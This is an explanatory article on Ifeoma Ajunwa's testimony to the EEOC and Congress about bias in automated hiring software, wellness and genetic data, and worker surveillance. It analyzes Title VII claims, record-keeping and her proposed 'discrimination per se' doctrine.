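# Ifeoma Ajunwa's testimony to the EEOC and Congress on AI in employment

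## Ajunwa's three appearances and the employment law they concerned

Ifeoma Ajunwa is a legal scholar who studies how employers use software and data to hire, monitor and manage workers. She testified on the subject in October 2016 and January 2023 before the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against employment discrimination, and in February 2020 before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. She argued that hiring software and workplace data collection can produce discrimination that is hard to detect under existing law, and proposed a new legal claim, compulsory audits and new privacy statutes. She is now the Asa Griggs Candler Professor of Law at Emory Law School and founding director of its AI and Future of Work Program, according to the *Bio* page of her website.

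Much of the testimony concerned automated hiring systems, meaning software that collects, screens, scores or ranks job applications or interviews. In her written statement to the House, *Prepared Testimony of Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa* (2020), she traced their history to 1994, when sites such as Monster.com began to offer searchable job advertisements taken from newspapers. Later in the 1990s employers put simplified application forms online and bought software to manage the applications. A posting that had once drawn 20 applications could now draw hundreds within minutes, and the software gradually moved from finding and tracking candidates to helping select them. By January 2023 some 83% of employers, and 99% of Fortune 500 companies, used some form of automated tool in hiring, according to Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the EEOC, as reported in *AI can lead to employment discrimination*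 (2023) by the Boston broadcaster GBH. The figures do not show how many employers let software reject people, because "some form of automated tool" is a broad category.

### The three appearances

On 13 October 2016 the EEOC held a public meeting, *Big Data in the Workplace*, at its Washington headquarters. Ajunwa was then an assistant professor at the University of the District of Columbia School of Law and a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The EEOC (2016) announced six other panelists: its own chief analyst, Kelly Trindel; Eric Dunleavy of DCI Consulting, for the Society for Human Resource Management; Michael Housman of hiQ Labs; Michal Kosinski of the Stanford Graduate School of Business; Marko Mrkonich of the law firm Littler Mendelson; and Kathleen Lundquist, an organizational psychologist who headed the consultancy APTMetrics. Ajunwa warned that data brokers could acquire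 employees' health and genetic information, and that it could end up in employers' analytics. Data & Society, a research institute she was affiliated with, published the opening of her remarks.

Ajunwa testified before the House Subcommittee on Civil Rights and Human Services on 5 February 2020. By then she was an assistant professor at Cornell University's Industrial and Labor Relations School. The subcommittee had asked her to cover automated hiring (particularly video interviews), workplace wellness programs and electronic surveillance. The official record, the House Committee on Education and Labor's *The Future of Work* (2021), lists three other witnesses. Jenny Yang had chaired the EEOC at the time of the 2016 meeting and had since joined the Urban Institute. Esther Lander, a partner at the law firm Akin Gump, had earlier worked on employment litigation at the Department of Justice.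 Peter Romer-Friedman ran the civil rights practice at the law firm Gupta Wessler.

Ajunwa thought the law needed changing, but Lander thought existing statutes already covered the new tools. Lander pointed out that few people had sued over the tools and that no published study showed them to be more discriminatory than paper-and-pencil tests. The shortage of lawsuits is weak evidence, though, because people are unlikely to sue over a program if they don't know it screened them out. Yang told the same hearing that people typically don't know why an employer didn't hire them.

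Ajunwa testified to the EEOC for the second time on 31 January 2023, at a hearing on discrimination in AI and automated systems. She was by then an associate professor at the University of North Carolina School of Law, where she directed a research program on AI decision-making. The EEOC's *Meeting of January 31, 2023* (2023) lists twelve witnesses in three panels. Ajunwa was on the third panel with Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Heather Tinsley-Fix of AARP and Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution. The first panel's witnesses were Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown University), Pauline Kim (Washington University in St. Louis), Jordan Crenshaw (US Chamber of Commerce) and ReNika Moore (American Civil Liberties Union). The second panel's witnesses were Manish Raghavan (MIT), the consultant Nancy Tippins, and two employment litigators, Gary Friedman of Weil, Gotshal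 & Manges and Adam Klein of Outten & Golden.

CWC's employer-side account, *EEOC Hearing Focuses On Risks In Using Artificial Intelligence In Employment Context* (2023), described the twelve witnesses as academics and worker advocates and noted that no AI developer took part. That description leaves out the Chamber of Commerce, which represents business. The absence of developers is a more serious gap, because they know best what their products measure.

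In her written statement for that hearing, *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*, she mentioned only her 2016 and 2020 appearances. Her current biography refers to testimony before Congress without naming a later hearing. The CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives, lists four witnesses for the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections' hearing on AI's economic impact on workers, and Ajunwa is not among them. The public record therefore shows that she testified at one congressional hearing.

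### What testimony can lead to

Witnesses are invited to submit a written statement, summarize it aloud and answer questions, but the body that invited them does not have to act on their testimony. In the House each witness had five minutes for the summary, and the whole hearing lasted about an hour and a half. Burrows said that the EEOC's 2023 hearing was meant to educate a wider audience and identify next steps for the agency, according to the law firm Cohen Milstein's *EEOC Starts New Year Targeting AI-Based Discrimination* (2023). After the 2016 meeting, Littler (2016) reported that the Commission had not indicated any plan to issue guidance or take other action. Yang later told the House that the agency had set up a task force and heard from Ajunwa, but had been slow to start partly because it lacked the technical staff to evaluate the systems.

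Congress can change the law itself, and has amended the central statute here, Title VII, several times. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A subcommittee gathers evidence for bills that both chambers would have to pass.

The EEOC must work within existing statutes. It receives complaints from workers, and Yang explained in 2020 that it can also open an investigation on its own initiative, which matters when no individual knows enough to complain. It can sue if it finds a violation, and it can publish guidance on how it interprets the law.

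The EEOC cannot make substantive rules under Title VII. Section 713 of the statute authorizes only procedural regulations, and in *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976) the Supreme Court held that EEOC guidelines under Title VII therefore lack the force of law. Yang called the agency's remaining power "sub-regulatory authority." Judges may find its guidance persuasive but need not follow it. Congress did authorize the EEOC to issue binding regulations under two other statutes that Ajunwa discussed, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), which limits employers' collection and use of genetic information.

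In her 2023 testimony, Ajunwa asked the EEOC to consider adding a third type of claim, which she calls discrimination per se, to Title VII. The agency can argue for a new claim but has no power to enact one. She had proposed the same idea in 2020 to Congress, which has that power.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The two existing claims under Title VII are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination against a person because of a protected trait, as when a recruiter throws out applications from women. Ajunwa told the EEOC that an applicant must in essence find the "smoking gun." That overstates the burden somewhat, since courts also accept circumstantial evidence of intent. Intent is still hard to prove when an employer has bought its hiring software from a vendor, because the employer can say, perhaps truthfully, that it did not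 know what the program was doing.

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. A plaintiff does not have to prove intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognized the claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

An impact case has three steps. Suppose a retailer screens applicants with an online personality test, and women pass it less often than men.

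1. The women who sue must show that the test causes the disparity.
2. The retailer must then prove that the test is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. In practice this usually means evidence that test scores predict performance on the job.
3. If the retailer succeeds, the women can still win by showing that another method would have served its needs with less harm to women, and that the retailer refused to adopt it.

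The law already puts a burden of proof on the employer, but only after the plaintiff has got past the first step. Lander and Ajunwa largely addressed different steps. Lander stressed the rigor of the second, in which an employer must document a strong connection between its screening criteria and the job, and cannot excuse itself by saying it relied on a vendor. Ajunwa worried that applicants would never get that far, because they need statistics that only the employer holds, if anyone has kept them at all.

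For the first step, federal agencies use a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal guidelines on how employers should justify tests and other selection procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men pass the retailer's test and 30 of 100 women do, the calculation is:

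30% ÷ 50% = 60%, which is below 80%.

The rule is a screening device and doesn't settle a case. If five of ten men and three of ten women passed, the ratio would be the same 60%, but chance could easily produce that gap. In a pool of many thousands, a ratio of 85% clears the threshold, but the difference may still be far too large to be due to chance. The calculation needs a count of everyone who applied, including the people the software turned away. Ajunwa told the House that employers typically lose the data trail of those applicants, so she wanted record-keeping built into the software.

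Both claims have gaps in coverage. Title VII protects employees and job applicants but not independent contractors. Age discrimination falls under a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Romer-Friedman told the House that two federal appeals courts had allowed only existing employees to bring impact claims under that law. That would exclude the older applicants whom hiring software is most likely to affect, and some of Ajunwa's examples concern them.

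### The "quantified worker"

In her 2020 statement, Ajunwa defined the "quantified worker" as a worker whose fit, productivity and wellness employers measure in minute detail with new technology. Hiring software scores fit, monitoring tools record productivity, and wellness programs collect health data. Cambridge University Press published her book *The Quantified Worker* in 2023.

Ajunwa called this quantification unprecedented in manner and degree. The claim about degree is easier to defend, since she also traced workplace monitoring back to the Taylorist practices of the early 20th century, when managers timed and standardized manual work. The concept usefully groups practices that the law treats separately. An applicant whom a program scores as a poor fit may have a claim under Title VII, while an employee who gives health data to a wellness program has to rely on the ADA and GINA. Workers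 have much less legal protection from surveillance. The Berkman Klein Center's notice of her testimony, *Ajunwa to Congress*, quotes her as saying that no federal laws protect workers from excessive surveillance.

Her 2020 statement dealt with traditional employees and left aside the gig economy, which she put at about 1% of the American workforce. It also assumed that people would still be doing the work. Citing a 2015 article by the economist David Autor, she predicted that no workplace would fully replace its human workers for "many decades," and that in the meantime people would encounter automation at every stage from hiring to dismissal. AI has advanced a great deal since she made that forecast in February 2020. Her legal argument doesn't depend on the forecast, because the question of discrimination comes up wherever software helps an employer decide whom to hire or keep.

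## Limits on employers' use of health, genetic and surveillance data

Ajunwa's first testimony to the EEOC, in October 2016, concerned the data that employers gather about their current workers. In the remarks that Data & Society published, she warned that few legal limits applied to the sale or reuse of health and genetic data, and that using it in employers' analytics would go against the spirit of the ADA and GINA. She drew the testimony largely from her papers on worker privacy. *Limitless Worker Surveillance* (2017), by Ajunwa, Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, gives the fuller argument.

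Much of the data comes from workplace wellness programs, which employers set up to promote health or prevent disease. Workers may fill in health questionnaires, take cholesterol and blood pressure tests, or wear fitness trackers. In 2013, 99% of American firms with at least 200 workers offered at least one such program, and by 2015 incentives to take part averaged $693 per employee.

The vendor that runs a workplace wellness program may not have to follow HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of medical records. HIPAA covers health plans, health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their transactions, and Ajunwa and colleagues thought it was unsettled whether wellness vendors counted as providers. The law covers a program that is part of a group health plan, but generally not one that the employer offers directly. In comments to the EEOC, the World Privacy Forum, a research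 group, wrote that the vendors' business often depends on combining data from many sources, including health claims, location records and grocery purchases.

The EEOC's chief analyst explained in *Written Testimony of Kelly Trindel* (2016) that employers could buy data from brokers and join it to their personnel records. The combined data could then affect someone's job. Some wellness firms already analyzed when workers stopped filling birth control prescriptions, which might suggest that a worker was planning to have a child.

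None of this evidence shows an employer refusing someone a job or a promotion because of wellness data. Walmart, for example, paid Castlight Health to analyze employee data and steer workers toward weight-loss programs, or toward physical therapy instead of expensive operations. This was intrusive, but its evident purpose was to cut medical bills.

The claim about missing legal limits is also more accurate for data brokers than for employers. The ADA requires employers to keep workers' medical information confidential and in separate files, and GINA forbids them to buy genetic information, with narrow exceptions. But neither law is well suited to a score calculated from step counts and shopping records, which can suggest an illness without containing a medical record.

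### Genetic testing and the gaps in GINA

In 2020 Ajunwa asked Congress to ban genetic testing in wellness programs. She cited two cases that predated GINA. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory had tested employees' blood and urine for syphilis, pregnancy and the sickle cell gene, and in 1998 a federal appeals court revived the employees' privacy and Title VII claims. The Burlington Northern railroad had tested workers for genetic markers of carpal tunnel syndrome, and settled with the EEOC in 2002. By 2020 employers were offering genetic tests as a benefit. Visa's covered the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and Aetna's covered heart disease, strokes and diabetes.

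Ajunwa said that such testing contradicts both the letter and the spirit of GINA. Her claim about the letter goes too far, because GINA has an exception for genetic information that employees provide voluntarily through a wellness program. She also warned that employers might rely on faulty results, saying that nine laboratories had disagreed at least 18% of the time. The article she cited for that figure is about which incidental findings specialists would report to patients, so it poorly supports a claim about laboratory error.

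Ajunwa called the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) "relatively toothless" because it does not allow disparate-impact claims. If an employer adopted a stamina test without looking at anyone's genes, and the test mostly screened out carriers of one gene variant, the carriers could not sue under GINA, even if the test was poor at predicting job performance. The law does work against an employer that openly demands DNA. In 2015, two workers in Georgia won $2.2 million in damages after their employer demanded DNA samples from them to find out who had been leaving feces in the workplace. Congress left the question of disparate-impact claims to a commission due in 2014, six years after the law passed. Ajunwa reported in 2020 that no such commission existed.

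Adding the claim would raise a problem that she did not address in her statement. To compare selection rates, someone must know which applicants carry the variant, and GINA generally forbids employers to find out. Plaintiffs could get tested and rely on population statistics, but that evidence would be weaker than the counts by race and sex that an employer can keep. The legal scholars Areheart and Roberts (2019) found GINA more valuable as a privacy law than as an antidiscrimination law, mainly because it stops employers from getting genetic information, and they proposed it as a model for protecting other employee data.

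### When is a wellness program voluntary?

Both the ADA and GINA allow wellness programs to collect otherwise prohibited information if employees take part voluntarily. Neither statute specifies how large a reward or penalty can be before participation stops being voluntary.

H.R. 1313, a 2017 House bill, would have exempted wellness programs from the relevant ADA and GINA prohibitions. Employers could have offered up to 30% off health insurance costs in exchange for genetic information, according to The Scientist's *House Bill Could Help Employers Dodge GINA*. All 22 Republicans on a House committee voted for the bill and all 17 Democrats voted against it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *House Republicans would let employers demand workers' genetic test results* (2017). PBS, which carried the same article, quoted civil rights lawyer Jennifer Mathis as saying that existing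 protections "would be pretty much eviscerated." Employers argued that the ADA and GINA were out of line with the laws on wellness programs. They had a point, since the Affordable Care Act expressly allowed rewards of up to 30% of the cost of coverage. The full House never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

The EEOC had meanwhile changed its position. In 2014 it sued Honeywell over penalties for employees who refused biomedical testing. It also sued Orion Energy Systems, which had made an employee pay her entire insurance premium because she declined to join its wellness program. A federal judge ruled in September 2016 that Orion's program was still voluntary because the employee had a choice, even if it was a hard one. By then the EEOC had issued rules that allowed incentives of up to 30% of the cost of individual coverage.

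AARP (2016), which represents older Americans, challenged the rules in court eleven days after Ajunwa's testimony. It argued that the penalties would on average double or triple the individual insurance costs of employees who kept their information private, and it quoted the EEOC's own argument against Honeywell. In August 2017 Judge John Bates held that the EEOC had not adequately explained why a 30% incentive left participation voluntary. He later vacated the incentive provisions, effective January 2019.

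The Commission discussed a replacement at its *Meeting of June 11, 2020*. In January 2021 it proposed limiting most incentives to trivial ones such as a water bottle, but withdrew the proposal a month later, after the change of administration. That left employers without a numerical limit under the ADA or GINA.

### Tracking workers off duty

Ajunwa also told the House about the history of workplace monitoring, from the Pinkerton detectives who infiltrated unions in the 1800s to GPS and keystroke logging. Henry Ford sent investigators to his workers' homes, but they could not watch every worker all the time. A phone app can cheaply record a worker's movements day and night.

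Her most striking example of the new technology was the microchip implanted under the skin. In 2006 CityWatcher became the first employer to implant the chips in workers, injecting two of them. The chip responds to a reader at close range, so it works more like a key card than a GPS tracker. Wisconsin banned compulsory implants, also in 2006, but in 2017 dozens of employees at Three Square Market, a technology company in the state, volunteered for implants.

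In *Arias v. Intermex*, a 2015 lawsuit, Myrna Arias alleged that her employer made her use Xora, an app that tracked her work phone around the clock. Arias had worked for Intermex, a money-transfer company, as a sales executive in California from February to May 2014, according to Courthouse News. She accepted the tracking during working hours but objected to it at other times, and compared the app to a prisoner's ankle monitor. She also alleged that her boss admitted using it to check how fast she drove when off duty.

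She said she removed the app, received a reprimand, and lost her job a few weeks later. She sued for invasion of privacy and wrongful termination, among other claims, seeking $500,000 in lost wages, according to CNN's *Woman fired after disabling GPS on work phone* (2015).

The case settled, so no court decided whether Arias's account was true or whether the tracking was lawful. Ajunwa testified that it settled in Arias's favor because of California's worker protection laws. OnLabor's *GPS Tracking of Employee Devices* reports only that it settled out of court.

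California protects workers' privacy better than most states. By contrast, a court applying Massachusetts law rejected the privacy claim of a man fired after a nicotine test, on the ground that he smoked openly in public. But even California's criminal law on electronic tracking applies only when the person tracked has not consented, so an employer can try to get around it by making consent a condition of the job.

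### The two proposed statutes

In her 2020 statement, Ajunwa proposed two federal laws that she and her co-authors had outlined in 2017. She described each in a single paragraph.

The Employee Privacy Protection Act would confine monitoring to the workplace and to job tasks, and would prohibit off-duty monitoring. It would have no exception for notice and consent, and workers could not waive it. Under the Act, Intermex could have tracked Arias on her sales visits but not at home in the evening, even if she had agreed to it. The Act would not limit intensive monitoring during working hours, such as keystroke logging.

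The Employee Health Information Privacy Act would clarify that existing health privacy laws protect information from a wellness program or from a device connected to someone's job, such as a fitness tracker. It would restrict employers' and vendors' access to the data and bar them from selling it without the employee's consent. An employee leaving the job could request that her record be destroyed. The 2017 version left out genetic information, on the ground that GINA already gave it stronger protection, but Ajunwa included it in 2020.

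Ajunwa did not say who would enforce either proposed law, or what an employer would have to pay for breaking it. HIPAA would be a weak model for enforcement because patients cannot sue under it directly. In a North Carolina case that Ajunwa and colleagues described, a patient used HIPAA's rules to show what standard of care her psychiatrist owed her, but she had to sue under state law.

What counts as "job tasks" would also cause disputes. A trucking company could argue that its drivers' sleep is part of the job because it affects road safety. Ajunwa and her co-authors had raised the same problem with a general privacy law modeled on Europe's, arguing that it would let employers call almost any surveillance work-related. Their narrower Act would need a definition of "job tasks" that employers could not stretch in the same way.

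### Should workers be able to consent?

One objection to a ban on waiver is that it restricts freedom of contract. The Act would forbid a delivery driver's employer from paying her an extra $200 a month to share her location at night, even if she fully understood the deal and wanted it. Ajunwa told the House that there is no true meeting of minds when the employee has no true choice. The 2017 article added that undue influence can undo a contract, and that workers could still buy tracking products for their own use.

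The appeal to undue influence isn't convincing. Courts usually look for improper pressure on a particular person, and needing a job doesn't normally count. If it did, many ordinary wage agreements would be void too. The article's comparison with the minimum wage is stronger. If applicants can waive the protection, an employer can hire only those who do, and an applicant who values her privacy loses the job to one who signs. A ban on waivers prevents that competition. It also takes a choice away from a driver who is willing to sign, but the employer usually has only a slight interest in what she does in the evening.

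The health privacy proposal oddly lets employers and vendors sell data with the employee's consent, even though an employer that can pressure someone into carrying a tracker can also pressure her into consenting to the sale. This is partly because the 2017 article presented this proposal and the one banning off-duty monitoring as alternatives, one narrower than the other, whereas Ajunwa offered them to Congress as a pair. The two don't fit together perfectly. A company fitness tracker that records sleep would seem to violate the ban on off-duty monitoring, yet the health proposal is written as if employers may keep collecting such data.

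Consent could still work for health data if workers could refuse without penalty. Under HIPAA, a doctor generally cannot refuse to treat a patient for not agreeing to unrelated disclosures. The proposed health law could likewise forbid employers to tie a job, a promotion or an insurance discount to permission to sell the worker's data. Without such a rule, Ajunwa's argument about bargaining power counts against her proposal, and an outright ban on sales would fit that argument better.

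### Guidance and legislation since the testimony

The EEOC took years to publish advice on wearable devices. Its fact sheet *Wearables in the Workplace*, issued in December 2024, covers devices with sensors that track workers' movements, bodies or location.

One example in the EEOC's fact sheet concerns Marco, whose employer makes him wear a watch that records his vital signs and gait. The EEOC explained that this does not meet the ADA's requirements for a voluntary health program and may be a medical examination, which the ADA restricts. "There is no high-tech exemption to the nation's civil rights laws," EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows said in the agency's announcement of the fact sheet (EEOC, 2024).

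The example corrects the 2017 article, which said that an employer may look without permission at data from any device it owns. An employer that owns the watch must still comply with the ADA. The ADA would have been little help to Arias, though, because a record of where someone drives is not in itself medical information. The fact sheet is not binding, and the Commission can withdraw it without a vote of Congress, but the limits on medical examinations are in the statute and would remain.

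The closest counterpart in Congress to Ajunwa's proposed ban on off-duty monitoring was the Stop Spying Bosses Act, which Senator Bob Casey and two colleagues introduced in February 2023. It would have required employers to disclose their surveillance, restricted the collection of off-duty data, and created a Labor Department division to enforce the rules. The bill lapsed in January 2025. That month, Argento, Kelley and O'Brien (2025), writing for employers, pointed to state laws on location tracking and biometric data, and to a memorandum on surveillance by the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board. The Board's new acting general counsel rescinded the memorandum the following month.

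Since 2022, New York State has required employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to give new employees written notice. Ajunwa considered this kind of protection inadequate. California has gone further since January 2023 by letting employees of larger businesses request the deletion of their personal data and opt out of its sale, subject to exceptions. Ajunwa's proposed health privacy law would be stricter on sales, since it would require the seller to get permission first. California's Assembly Bill 1331, introduced in 2025, came closer to her other proposal. It would give workers the right to leave their employer's surveillance devices behind when off duty.

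## Proving discrimination by hiring software

Ajunwa argued that hiring software can make discrimination harder to prove. A program can screen people out using proxy variables, which seem neutral but closely track a protected trait, as graduation year tracks age. It may keep no record of the applicants it rejects, and trade secrecy can hide its criteria. A rejected applicant then has no evidence of the employer's intent and no statistics to show disparate impact.

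Proxies can get into a system without anyone choosing them. Software trained on an employer's best performers favors applicants who resemble them. Ajunwa told the EEOC in 2023 that she and Daniel Greene had studied 135 texts on hiring platforms from 1990 to 2006 and found that vendors first advertised the platforms as a way to "clone your best worker." If an employer's best workers have mostly been white men, the software may give high scores for characteristics common among white men. Removing race and sex from the data does not solve the problem, because the software can still rely on proxies, as Pauline Kim said at the same hearing (EEOC transcript, *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems*, 2023).

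Using a proxy is not in itself illegal. Results on a fire department's strength test closely track sex, but the department may use the test if it can prove that the job requires that much strength. Ajunwa's argument therefore depends on proxies that exclude people without measuring anything the job requires.

### The evidence from Ajunwa's examples

Ajunwa told the EEOC about an attorney whom a company had hired to audit an automated hiring system. The system treated two variables as most relevant, the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. She said that Social Security records confirm that Jareds are mostly white and male, and that lacrosse is mainly a sport of well-funded schools in white neighborhoods. The published Social Security name records list sex but not race, so they support her claim that Jareds are mostly male but not that they are mostly white.

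The story comes second-hand from Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer, who told the news site Quartz in 2018 about a product his client had considered and rejected. He did not name the vendor. Few applicants are called Jared, so the effect on selection rates may have been small. Still, the example suggests that software can pick up absurd correlations and that an audit can find them.

Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is better documented. As Ajunwa told the House in 2020, the company's engineers in Edinburgh built models that picked out about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. She thought the engineers had probably trained it on the résumés of high performers. Jenny Yang told the same hearing that they had used ten years of submitted résumés, mostly from men, which matches the original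 2018 Reuters report. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Ajunwa acknowledged that the system had revealed a disparity in concrete numbers, which is harder to show with human recruiters.

Ajunwa's example of a job applicant blocked by an online form changed between hearings. In 2020 she described an Illinois man who could not complete an application because of built-in age restrictions. She cited letters that the state's attorney general, Lisa Madigan, sent to job sites on 1 March 2017, and an NPR report of 28 March. In 2023 she described a man in Massachusetts whose graduation year was missing from a drop-down menu, and cited a blog post from the day after the NPR report. Both versions probably go back to the Illinois complaint, so they should count as one example. Ajunwa also said that Madigan's investigation had revealed violations of the Age Discrimination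 in Employment Act, but an attorney general's inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law.

In the last example, Ajunwa and Greene themselves tried to apply for a part-time job at a major retailer and could not complete the form without declaring unlimited availability. Ajunwa expected this requirement to exclude more women than men, because women are more often caregivers. That is plausible, but she gave no figures for how many women and men it excluded.

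The Jared and Amazon stories show that software can learn proxies, but there is no evidence that either system kept anyone from getting a job. The menu and the retailer's form did stop people from applying, but they were ordinary web forms with no machine learning. All four examples support the claim that hiring software can discriminate. They can't show how often it does, or whether it is worse than the recruiters it replaces.

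### Applicants who leave no record

The retailer's form also shows how missing records can hide a difference in hiring rates. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women start an application. A question about availability stops 10 men and 40 women, and the software keeps no record of them. The employer then hires 18 men and 12 women. That is 20% of the recorded applicants of each sex, but 18% of the men and 12% of the women who started.

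| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, among recorded applicants | 18 of 90 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Hired, among all who started | 18 of 100 (18%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 0.67 |
| Got past the availability question | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 |

The employer's own records show no disparity, but counting all applicants gives hiring rates of 18% and 12%. The ratio between them is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. With so few hires, chance could explain that difference, but it could hardly explain the difference between pass rates of 90% and 60% at the availability question. With a record of that step, a plaintiff could also identify the practice responsible for the disparity, as plaintiffs normally must.

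Missing records do not always defeat a claim. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a woman challenged Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The Supreme Court accepted national figures on height and weight, partly because people who knew they fell short might never apply. Women could similarly challenge a requirement to be available at any hour by using survey data on who is free to work those hours. Such statistics work for a requirement stated on the application form, but not for a score from a formula that applicants never see.

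Ajunwa cited only Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), without a page number, for her claim that employers typically lose the data of rejected applicants. The record-keeping mandate she proposed to Congress would cover completed but unsuccessful applications and those that people couldn't finish because of a design feature. In 2023 she asked the EEOC to announce that the Uniform Guidelines should govern the design of hiring software, including the retention of both kinds of record.

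EEOC regulations already required employers to keep completed applications, generally for one year and for longer once someone filed a charge. The Uniform Guidelines also require records that allow an employer to assess the impact of its selection procedures, as the law firm Seyfarth explained in *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026). If an employer has not kept those records and a group is underrepresented in the job, federal agencies may infer adverse impact. So if employers were losing the data on rejected applicants, many were breaking rules already in force.

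Keeping records of unfinished applications would be a bigger change. Under the federal agencies' published answers on the Uniform Guidelines, someone who voluntarily withdraws no longer counts as an applicant. An employer could argue that a woman who closed the form at the availability question had withdrawn.

California's 2025 regulations go further than federal law but don't clearly close this gap. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep applications and data from automated decision systems for four years. The previous requirement for personnel records was two years. The rules also count people as applicants if discrimination deterred them from applying, except for record-keeping purposes.

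Records of unfinished applications would be little use without the applicant's sex and race. Representative Mark Takano asked Ajunwa how employers could check for bias if applicants withheld such information. She replied that employers can't compel applicants to disclose it but can compare the people who applied with the people they hired, according to the House Committee on Education and Labor. To include people who didn't finish the form in that comparison, an employer would have to ask for their sex and race at the start.

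Ajunwa also worried that applicants' data could move between employers and lead to "algorithmic blackballing." The mandate could increase that risk, because more records would mean more data to pass on. Congress could limit the records' use to audits and legal claims, but her proposal did not include this limit.

### Trade secrets

Lander told the House that vendors could not "hide behind the so-called black box." Under the Uniform Guidelines, a study that justifies a selection procedure must describe what the procedure measures. But an employer needs to justify its software only if the software has an adverse impact, so this requirement is of little help to a rejected applicant who is deciding whether to sue.

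Secrecy is less of an obstacle once a lawsuit is under way. Judges can require a company to show its trade secrets to the other side's lawyers and experts under a confidentiality order. Title VII also lets plaintiffs challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if they can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis, so they may not need to know which variable caused the disparity.

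### Discrimination per se

Ajunwa proposes a third claim, discrimination per se. An applicant would not need statistics, only to point to a feature of an automated hiring system that seems egregiously discriminatory toward a protected group. The burden of proof would then shift to the employer, which would have to use audits of the system to show that the feature has no disparate impact.

In the retailer's case, a mother who cannot work nights would point to the availability question on an application for part-time work. The retailer would then have to prove that women got past the question about as often as men did. If it had kept no records, it would probably lose. The best argument for the proposal is that it puts the burden on the party that can collect the data and gives that party a reason to do so.

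Ajunwa left the courts to define which features would be egregious enough, just as they have developed other American legal doctrines case by case. She borrowed the idea for her new claim from tort law, where breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself. But a safety statute sets out in advance what people must do, and an employer facing her claim would have no such standard until judges had decided enough cases.

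She also left the employer's defenses unclear. Under existing law, an employer can win by justifying a practice that causes a disparity. In 2023 she mentioned only disproving the disparity as a way to answer a claim of discrimination per se. Read literally, this would let a plaintiff defeat a fire department's strength test even if the job fully justified it. Congress could avoid that result by letting the employer either disprove the disparity or justify the practice.

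A more basic difficulty is that the applicant must know about the feature to challenge it. She can see a question on a form, but she would not know that a secret formula had rejected her for not being named Jared. The new claim would therefore help most with visible requirements, which plaintiffs can sometimes already challenge with population statistics, as in *Dothard*. It would help with hidden criteria only if applicants could see audit results. It would not apply to the graduation-year menu, because Title VII does not cover age.

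Ajunwa also proposed that if the law required employers to audit their hiring systems, a court could treat an employer's willful neglect of that duty as initial evidence of intent to discriminate. She reasoned that some companies use software built only for them, so nobody else could discover a bias in it. The rule would also give employers a reason to check for bias, which can otherwise seem riskier than not checking. In 2026, the law firm Ogletree Deakins warned employers that their candid analysis of their own hiring data could become evidence against them, and suggested running it through lawyers to keep it confidential.

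Neglect is still different from wanting to exclude women or Black applicants. The difference affects what a plaintiff can win, since Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. Ajunwa would infer intent only from willful neglect, which makes the inference more reasonable, and the employer could presumably rebut it.

Ajunwa anticipated the objection that her proposals would burden employers. She replied that employers save time and money by automating, and that they must supervise software just as they must supervise human hiring managers. This argument justifies some duty to check the software, but it is less persuasive for a small business that buys a standard product and can't see inside it. In that case, the vendor could do the checking once for many customers.

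Ajunwa said she was building on a 2017 article by the legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, which had proposed a narrower rule. The plaintiff would still have to show a disparity, and the employer would then have to explain why its model predicts job performance, not just show a correlation. Lander thought the Uniform Guidelines already required much of this. In her example, an employer could not justify software that had learned to prefer one zip code, however strongly zip code correlated with success at work. But neither approach helps an applicant who cannot show a disparity.

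Discrimination per se would also conflict with the text of Title VII, which since 1991 has required the plaintiff to show that a practice causes a disparate impact. The EEOC plans to withdraw the presumption in its 1980 national origin guidelines that English-only rules at work can violate Title VII, and has cited that requirement as a reason. Its 2026 regulatory agenda called the presumption contrary to the 1991 law, according to Ogletree Deakins. The same text binds courts, so adopting discrimination per se would require an act of Congress.

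### Lawsuits over hiring software

The EEOC obtained a settlement in *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* without proving as much as a trial would have required. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach students in China. In 2022, the EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants as a result. One applicant had discovered the rule by applying again with a later birth date, which got her an interview. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and paid $365,000 in 2023. The applicant's test worked because the alleged rule was simple, but changing one fact would reveal much less about software that weighs hundreds of them.

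Discrimination is harder to prove when the employer has bought its software from a vendor. In 2020 Representative Bobby Scott asked whether such an employer would be immune from a claim of intentional discrimination. Ajunwa called this a "gray area," because the employer might have had no intent and the software might not have kept the data to show impact. Yang and Lander testified at the same hearing that employers remain responsible for the tools they buy. They were right about disparate impact, since an employer can't defend itself by saying it didn't know how the software works.

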